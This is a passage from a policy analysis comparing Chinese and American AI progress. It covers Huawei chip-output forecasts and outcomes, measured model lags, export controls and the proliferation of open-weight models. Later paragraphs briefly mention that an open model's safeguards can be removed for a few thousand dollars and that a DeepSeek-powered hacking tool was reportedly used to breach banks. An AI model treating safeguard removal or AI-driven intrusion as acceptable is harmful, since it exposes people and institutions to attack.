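In its May evaluation, CAISI described the overall gap as widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questioned this finding and suggested that the agency probably had a political agenda. In July, CAISI reported a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, which is some evidence against that suspicion.

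A lag measured in months can also stay the same while the gap in ability changes. If American models start improving twice as fast, as METR found at Anthropic, a Chinese model that stays six months behind is behind by twice as much ability. Most of these comparisons also leave out models that American companies have not released, so China is probably further behind the best American AI than the table shows.

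### Three official statements from one week in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that production capacity for Ascend AI chips at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, "will be at or below 200,000" in 2025, and that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China. A congressman had asked whether 200,000 was the government's official figure, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. That same week David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones, according to Swarajya.

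| Statement | Horizon | Assumed constraint | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei can make at most 200,000 Ascend chips | End of 2025 | Export controls | Too low: estimates run from about 300,000 to 812,000 |
| Most or all of them will go to China | End of 2025 | None stated, though low output would help explain it | Held |
| Chinese models are 3 to 6 months behind | None stated, but implies that they would match June's American models by December 2025 | None stated | Probably too short a lag |

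IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in 2025. In September of that year, Patel and colleagues had estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 in total, so very few can have gone abroad. *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025) gives the lowest estimate, citing a Bloomberg report based on people familiar with Huawei's plans. They said Huawei would make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025. Even that implies about 300,000 910C chips in 2025, not counting Huawei's other Ascend chips.

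Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) indicates that export controls were the reason for expecting so few chips. But Huawei already had a large stock of foreign parts. It had used shell companies to order dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) reported this in March, three months before Kessler spoke, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The center also reported that Huawei had stockpiled enough memory for more than a year of production.

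In June, it was easy to estimate how many 910C chips Huawei could make. Each chip needs two dies, so two million dies could make a million chips. About 75 percent survived being joined together, which leaves 750,000, the figure in Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Patel and colleagues later estimated the stockpile at 2.9 million dies, but the 805,000 chips they expected in 2025 would need only about 1.46 million.

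Kessler might have meant only chips whose dies Huawei could get made in China, in which case the forecast could have been closer to the truth. But to judge how much computing power China would have, a lawmaker needed a count of all the chips, including those with dies made abroad. The 1995 missile forecast had also focused on what a country could build by itself. Kessler did warn Congress against "a false sense of security" and said China was catching up quickly.

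Sacks seems to have overestimated China's models, within a few days of another American official underestimating its supply of chips. UK AISI put the lag at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, though only for cyber skills, and CAISI later described the usual overall lag as roughly eight months. Sacks's range fits GLM-5.2, a year later, much better.

The House chairmen wrote in November 2026 that nobody could still assume Chinese models "remain safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Six months is still close to the lag Barry measured, but that lag is no longer safe because a model six months behind can now build complete exploits.

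UK AISI cautioned in July that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. About two months later, GLM-5.3 came close enough to alarm Anthropic. Anyone who had projected Kimi K3's poor exploit results forward would have expected this to take much longer.

### Have export controls slowed China?

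The best evidence is the shortage of memory. Each of Huawei's 910C chips needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip quickly enough for large AI models. Patel and colleagues calculated that China had obtained 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for about 1.6 million chips. They expected the Chinese manufacturer CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. With enough memory, they thought, Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips that year.

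Controls have also kept SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips in China, from adopting newer manufacturing methods, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, down from about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank them because it now depends much more on SMIC, which has trouble making large dies without defects. The stock of TSMC dies had hidden this weakness.

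Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Huawei would probably produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing power as the United States in 2026. CFR had concluded that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which it called a very aggressive assumption, China would remain far behind because each Huawei chip is so much weaker than Nvidia's. IDC's count turned out to be almost exactly 800,000. Kessler's figure was probably about four times too low, yet the United States kept a very large lead in computing power.

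Critics of the current export controls point to how much technology still reaches China. Witnesses in Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) blamed weak enforcement, too few staff and allies' looser rules. Japan and the Netherlands often match new American restrictions six months late or never, and Chinese firms use the delay to buy years' worth of equipment. Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to China in the month between the announcement and enforcement of one set of controls. The restrictions have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, where they sold 1.65 million AI cards in 2025.

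The evidence on models is harder to interpret than the evidence on chips, because China's steady lag of six to eight months could mean that controls are stopping it from catching up or that they are failing to push it further behind. Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek's newest models would have appeared sooner without controls, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of one of them. But distillation and published research let Chinese developers reach a given level with less computing power than the first developer needed. Controls have very probably reduced how much AI China can train and run, but their effect on when its best model appears is much less certain.

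A forecast that relies on export controls also has to account for the possibility that the US government will change them. The 1995 missile estimate assumed that no foreign government would sell an ICBM, and the Gates panel warned that a supplier's interests can change. The US government sets the rules for AI chip exports, and it allowed H200 sales to China seven months after Kessler's forecast. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already said that the United States needed to resume some Nvidia sales so that China would restart shipments of materials vital to American industry.

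### How far the comparison with missiles holds

Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, called sales of the best AI chips to China "the modern equivalent of selling rockets to the Soviets", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). Chips resemble missile parts in some ways. The Gates panel thought that a country with the right missile parts would still take a long time to make them work together. Huawei had millions of dies, but a shortage of memory limited how many chips it could finish, and a quarter of its 910Cs failed when it joined the dies.

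Model weights are different because they arrive as a finished product and cost almost nothing to copy. Unlike a country that sells a missile, Zhipu can give GLM-5.3 to everyone and still have it. One release also reaches all potential users at once. The 1995 drafters could rate 18 countries separately, but the chances that 18 groups will get an open-weight model all depend on whether one developer publishes it. A developer can cut off the users of a closed model but can't recall copies of an open one, and the House chairmen estimate that removing an open model's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

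Recipients can often get enough computing power to use an AI model on a small scale. CAISI needed its own cloud servers with advanced Nvidia chips to run GLM-5.2, but such servers are easy to rent in most countries. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt to break into its simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A small criminal group can afford many such attempts. A country that wants to use AI throughout its economy and armed forces needs an enormous number of chips, which is much harder to get.

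Integrating a model takes time even for a company with skilled engineers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, which is about as long as the measured lag between Chinese and American models. Adding a new model is presumably slow too. A hacker who needs only a model and a ready-made tool can skip most of this work. According to press reports that the House chairmen cite, an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026.

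A downloaded model also stops improving unless its new owner can train it further or its developer releases another. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Whether an old copy is good enough depends on what its owner wants to do. A bank robber only needs a model good enough to get past the bank's defences, though those may improve too. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models spread. A government trying to stay level with the best American AI has a harder task, because its copy falls behind as newer models appear.
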